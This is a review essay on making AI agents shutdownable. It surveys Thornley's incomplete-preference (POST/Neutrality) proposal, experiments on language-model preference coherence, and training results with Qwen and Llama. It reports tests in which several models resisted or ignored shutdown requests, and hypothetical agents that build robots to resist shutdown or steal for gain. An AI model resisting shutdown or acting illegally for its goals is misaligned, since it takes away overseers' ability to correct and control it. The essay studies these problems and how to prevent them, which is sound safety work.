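Thornley's conditions concern preferences between lotteries over an agent's entire life. Experiments on language models have tested much simpler choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers from repeated trials. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle,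 in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Larger models also chose more decisively, which the researchers interpreted as a form of emerging completeness.

That result is weak evidence about Completeness in Thornley's sense. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences, though it is not decisive. A model that chooses each option half the time might be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and a forced choice can't distinguish the two. A better test would improve one option slightly and check whether the model now prefers it. The reports of the experiments described here don't include such a test.

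Giving models a neutral option changes the results considerably. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Equal Preference" suggests indifference, while "Depends" could indicate a preferential gap or a need for more information. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that models value lives in some countries more than in others. It found a similar hierarchy without a neutral option, but adding one made the scores more uniform across countries.

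The evidence for transitivity is stronger, though it varies with the subject. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000, where 1 means no violations. Their "completeness" score measured only how reliably a model gave one of the permitted answers, so it doesn't show whether the models have preferential gaps.

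Buchanan and Foster also tested whether adding a third portfolio, worse than one already on offer, changed the odds of choosing between the original two. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Option Set Independence, but it is stricter, because a model whose chance of choosing A over B falls from 90% to 70% fails the test even though it still favours A. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were relatively stable and that the instability mattered mainly near indifference, where any safety method that relies on an exact tie would be most exposed.

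Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less stable rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven moral principles at six levels of severity, with each pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices. When an option counted as preferred if the model chose it at least half the time, 36 sets fitted a single ranking. Random choices among seven items would do so only about once in 400 attempts, so the models' choices were far from random. But with a 90% threshold, only 8 sets fitted a ranking. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the pattern of departures from a single ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

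Averaging hid much of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across severity levels and presentation orders, four of the five models had transitive preferences and nearly the same ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over presentation orders, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles.

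Another possibility is that a model combines several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this based on comparisons of city populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues found less support for it, since only 13 of their 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. If the proposal is correct, a model may have no single preference relation for the Second Theorem to apply to.

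These experiments suggest that transitivity is a reasonable approximation for simple choices but a poor one for some moral choices. They barely test Completeness. Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, tested models that answered without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to agents that deliberate over long tasks. Violating the conditions also wouldn't make a model safe, because a model that ranks moral principles inconsistently could still consistently prefer finishing its work to shutting down.

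Shutdown tests measure behaviour, but they don't reveal whether a model's preferences meet the theorem's conditions. A model may continue working because it distrusts the request, or stop because it respects the request despite preferring to finish. Thorstad discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, reports 63,000 tests on seven models, with shutdown requests inserted into recorded tasks. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of task, and the highest rate for any model was 11.7%. Some said the request looked suspicious, while others put the task first.

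## Whether incomplete preferences remove the incentive

The Second Theorem doesn't apply to an agent that violates one of its conditions. Without Completeness, the fact-counting agent can keep its rankings among short trajectories and among long ones, and have a preferential gap in all 36 pairs of a short trajectory and a long one. Transitivity still holds, because the agent weakly prefers one trajectory to another only when they have the same length, so all the trajectories in a chain of weak preferences have the same length.

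The same pattern is possible with Completeness if only strict preference has to be transitive. If we treat every gap as indifference, the agent weakly prefers at least one of any two trajectories to the other, and its strict preferences don't change. But full Transitivity then fails, because the agent weakly prefers the long life with 0 facts to the short life with 3, and the short life with 3 to the long life with 5, yet does not weakly prefer the long life with 0 facts to the long life with 5.

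These two agents have the same strict preferences, so they differ only in their labels. In a later statement of the theorem, Thornley removes the choice of label by defining indifference in terms of improvements and worsenings, so the renamed gaps still count as gaps. He dropped the definition based on weak preference because it is hard to state using only an agent's dispositions to choose.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

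Thornley proposes training agents to have this pattern, which he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between different-length ones. The gaps in its preferences are much wider than most human ones. Someone torn between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be torn when the mint comes with chocolate chips, but a large enough change would give them a preference. No number of extra facts would make a POST agent prefer a long life to a short one. Thornley sees no reason why a gap must have a maximum size.

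POST puts almost no restriction on the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it could work even if training has given the agent the wrong goals. Thornley also expects POST to be easier to instil than good goals or a general aversion to resisting shutdown, because it is simple and doesn't depend on complex human preferences.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose each. Others, including John Wentworth and David Lorell, use a different notion, in which an agent that lacks a preference keeps whichever option it already has.

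Under Thornley's definition, POST alone is not enough. When a POST agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button, it has no preference between Leave, Prevent and Cause, just like an agent with an exact tie. It picks among them at random, so it sometimes tries to block the button. The proposal therefore needs a way to turn the lack of preference about length into reliably leaving the button alone.

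### From gaps to Neutrality

Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, however different the probabilities are. For example, if resisting shutdown gives a 1% chance of an early shutdown and a 99% chance of a late one, and allowing shutdown reverses those probabilities, the two lotteries are same-length. He argues that competent agents in the real world always choose between same-length lotteries, because an agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that estimate in light of evidence, and might accept any bet against that length, however bad the terms.

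The argument then relies mainly on two conditions. The first is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

The second is a dislike of accepting worse outcomes to shift probability between things the agent doesn't rank. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the spin. More exactly, take a lottery X with parts X₁ to Xₙ, none of which the agent prefers to another, and a lottery Y with parts Y₁ to Yₙ. Every part has positive probability, but the probabilities in X and Y may differ. If the agent weakly prefers each part of X to the matching part of Y, and strictly prefers at least one, it prefers X to Y.

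We can divide any two same-length lotteries into parts by trajectory length. By the first condition, the agent has no preference between parts of different lengths, so the second condition applies. The result is Neutrality: if X is at least as good as Y at every possible length and better at some length, the agent reliably chooses X. The agent therefore won't accept worse outcomes at some lengths, with no improvement at others, to shift probability between lengths.

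Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip in the first timestep but is much more likely to reach the second, where it would make two more.

| | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
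| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected total of paperclips would resist. The neutral agent compares the options at each length and chooses Allow, which yields one more paperclip at both.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you end up in jail, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores how paying affects your chance of going to jail. Thornley had discussed a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car. The driver's reasoning fails because they would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a broken one. The paperclip agent doesn't similarly prefer two paperclips in a longer life to one in a shorter life, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. It may still serve people poorly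 if they wanted more paperclips.

### When resisting has a cost

Neutrality rules out resistance only if, for every available way of resisting, the agent also has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at some length. For choices among more than two options, Thornley also assumes that the agent rejects any option it ranks below another and chooses at random among the rest. Together with Neutrality, these conditions imply that the agent never resists.

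The condition can hold even if resisting shutdown disadvantages the agent only slightly. Thornley thinks it almost always holds, because resisting nearly always uses resources that the agent could have put toward its goal. Developers can also add to the disadvantage, for example by giving the agent an aversion to resisting. An aversion too weak to control an ordinary agent could be enough for a neutral one.

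However, spending resources does not guarantee that resisting is worse at each length. Suppose the paperclip agent regards surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make ten paperclips in the second timestep instead of two. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips at the shorter length and 10 at the longer one, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown. Each option is better at one length, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between them.

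Thornley replies that surviving after a token effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his version of the case, the agent prefers a token effort that yields 11 paperclips at the longer length and raises its chance of surviving from 10% to only 10.01%. He also expects evidence about whether people will let the agent carry on to matter more than evidence about its power. These predictions about what agents will believe are reasonable, but none of the conditions guarantees them.

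Neutrality also leaves many ordinary decisions unsettled. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley uses Transitivity and some further assumptions to derive a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent adds up an option's expected utilities for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. If utility equals dollars, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down.

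Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries, which on Thornley's account are the only ones it will face in deployment. The Second Theorem's rule for ties therefore applies again to these lotteries. But a change now counts as an improvement only if it makes the lottery better at some length, so a higher chance of a long life doesn't count. The preference gaps matter earlier, in training the agent to ignore that chance.

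### Whether the gaps would last

Agents with incomplete preferences may be exploitable. Suppose the fact-counting agent has a long life with 5 facts. It has no preference between that and a short life with 3 facts, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short life and a long life with 4 facts, so it may swap again and end up with 4 facts when it could have kept 5. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump, and an agent that foresaw it might complete its preferences to protect itself.

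Thornley answers with resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down will not make the second swap. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets the past affect present preferences. Thornley replies that designers need only know that an agent can behave this way. But once the agent has given up the long life with 5 facts, this policy makes it reliably keep its short life rather than swap it for the long life with 4, as if it preferred the short one.

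Wentworth and Lorell raised a harder objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto a trade. Members who expect to disagree about several trades can all gain by agreeing in advance to make concessions, and such an agreement makes the agent's preferences complete.

The fact-counting agent can face this incentive. Suppose it has an even chance of a short life or a long life, each with 1 fact, and in either case will be offered a life of the other length with 2 facts. If it commits beforehand to accept either offer, it will find 2 facts instead of 1 and still have an even chance of each length. A neutral agent prefers to make that commitment, and will then act as if it preferred the long life in one case and the short life in the other.

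In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen answered the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated choices. He proposed a rule for choosing among plans, proved that an agent following the rule avoids plans it ranks below another available plan, and argued that following the rule need not make the agent's preferences complete. But the rule doesn't remove the neutral agent's reason to bind itself in advance.

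Thornley accepts that such reasons exist and that they can lead to resistance. In one of his examples, an agent that makes money is about to see a coin toss. After heads, it will have a long run but earn nothing more. After tails, it would earn another $3 if it survived, but it will probably shut down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown after tails. The robot raises the average total in long runs from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them are profitable. The total in short runs stays at $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot.

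Without the robot, the agent would have no reason to pay for resistance once it had seen the coin. Thornley replies that commitments take resources. If utility equals dollars and both lengths count equally, a Neutrality+ agent would not build this robot if it cost more than about 42 cents. He also notes that neutral agents violate Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, which exposes them to other money pumps and gives them another possible reason to change their preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult, to take substantial resources and to be easy for people to notice. So the proposal's stability depends partly on how many resources an agent needs to bind or modify itself.

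### Training agents to be neutral

The training method reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested it in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents that collected coins in small grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. An agent played the same grid 64 times in a row and could not observe its earlier choices, so it could vary the length of its trajectories only by choosing at random.

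For each coin, the reward was the coin's value divided by the most the agent could have collected at that length, then multiplied by

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k).

Here i is the number of the current run, N is the number of earlier runs with the same length, and k is the number of available lengths. Suppose there are two lengths and the first two runs were both long. The multiplier for the third run is then 0.9 if it is long and about 1.11 if it is short. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under this scheme chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

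They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins that the agent collected at its chosen length, with later coins discounted slightly. In the main grid, agents trained in the usual way scored 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness, while agents trained with the new reward scored 0.995 and 0.900. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other, so the method does not require the rewards for different lengths to be exactly equal.

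These agents used lookup tables and were tested on the same grids they trained on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks and tested them on new grids. Conventionally trained agents scored 0 for neutrality and between 0.64 and 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the gain in usefulness, and suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting.

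The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports fine-tuning two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that each offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long trajectory. On 500 new prompts, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always chose the better result for the length they chose.

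A harder test measured whether the models would give up points to influence shutdown, which their training had not covered. In one prompt, a model drafting a speech had a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late shutdown with a score of 9. Intervening would change those chances to 30% and 70% and lower its score by one point in either case. The expected score would rise from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would decline to intervene.

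| | Average probability of intervening | Prompts where intervening was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 22.7% | 0% |

The improvement is large, and it is the best evidence so far that training for POST also produces some neutrality. But Neutrality requires an agent to decline reliably, so by Thornley's definition a model that intervenes 30% of the time still lacks the preference it needs. Qwen was close to indifferent when intervening didn't lower its score, as the theory predicts, so its tendency to decline depends heavily on that penalty. Llama learned a broader reluctance to intervene, even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. The models also only answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown, so the results are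 weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up large gains from longer runs. In his example, an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect two. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

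The later training paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, acknowledges that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Neither paper uses that measure, because it would reward agents for preferring longer runs, and such agents might resist shutdown. Thornley's fuller answer is that a Neutrality+ agent can still invest for the long term and pursue its goals well at each run length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves testing that claim experimentally to future work.

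One of Thornley's cases shows how much a neutral agent can give up. An agent can earn $1 legally, with a 99% chance of surviving to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 1% chance of surviving to earn the $100. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing leaves it a dollar better off whether or not it survives. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts. That is a good reply when the harm from the first mistake is small enough to repair.

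Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that extended its life whenever the gains were large enough would also have a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that the loss is worth accepting only if agents would otherwise be dangerously resistant to shutdown, which he doubts. Operators could avoid part of the loss by setting the length of a task themselves instead of leaving the agent to ask for more time.

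### Incompleteness in human preferences

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also concludes that safe AI requires incomplete preferences, but the preferences are those of the human whom the system serves. In the paper's model, a robot learns what a person wants from the person's choices, and can either act alone or defer to the person. Someone who must choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. This makes a rational person look error-prone to the robot, and a robot that doesn't represent its own uncertainty about the person's preferences will never defer. Letting people say that two options are incomparable removes this problem.

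For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a quite different approach from POST, in which the robot gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on its task can justify disobeying it. Such preferences can be complete and transitive, and they fall under the Second Theorem's exception for an agent that prefers obedience however many facts are at stake. The proposal avoids preference gaps and random choice, but Benavoli and colleagues note that this priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. In their game, the person gives the instruction before the robot acts, so the result doesn't cover a robot that tries to stop the person from giving it.
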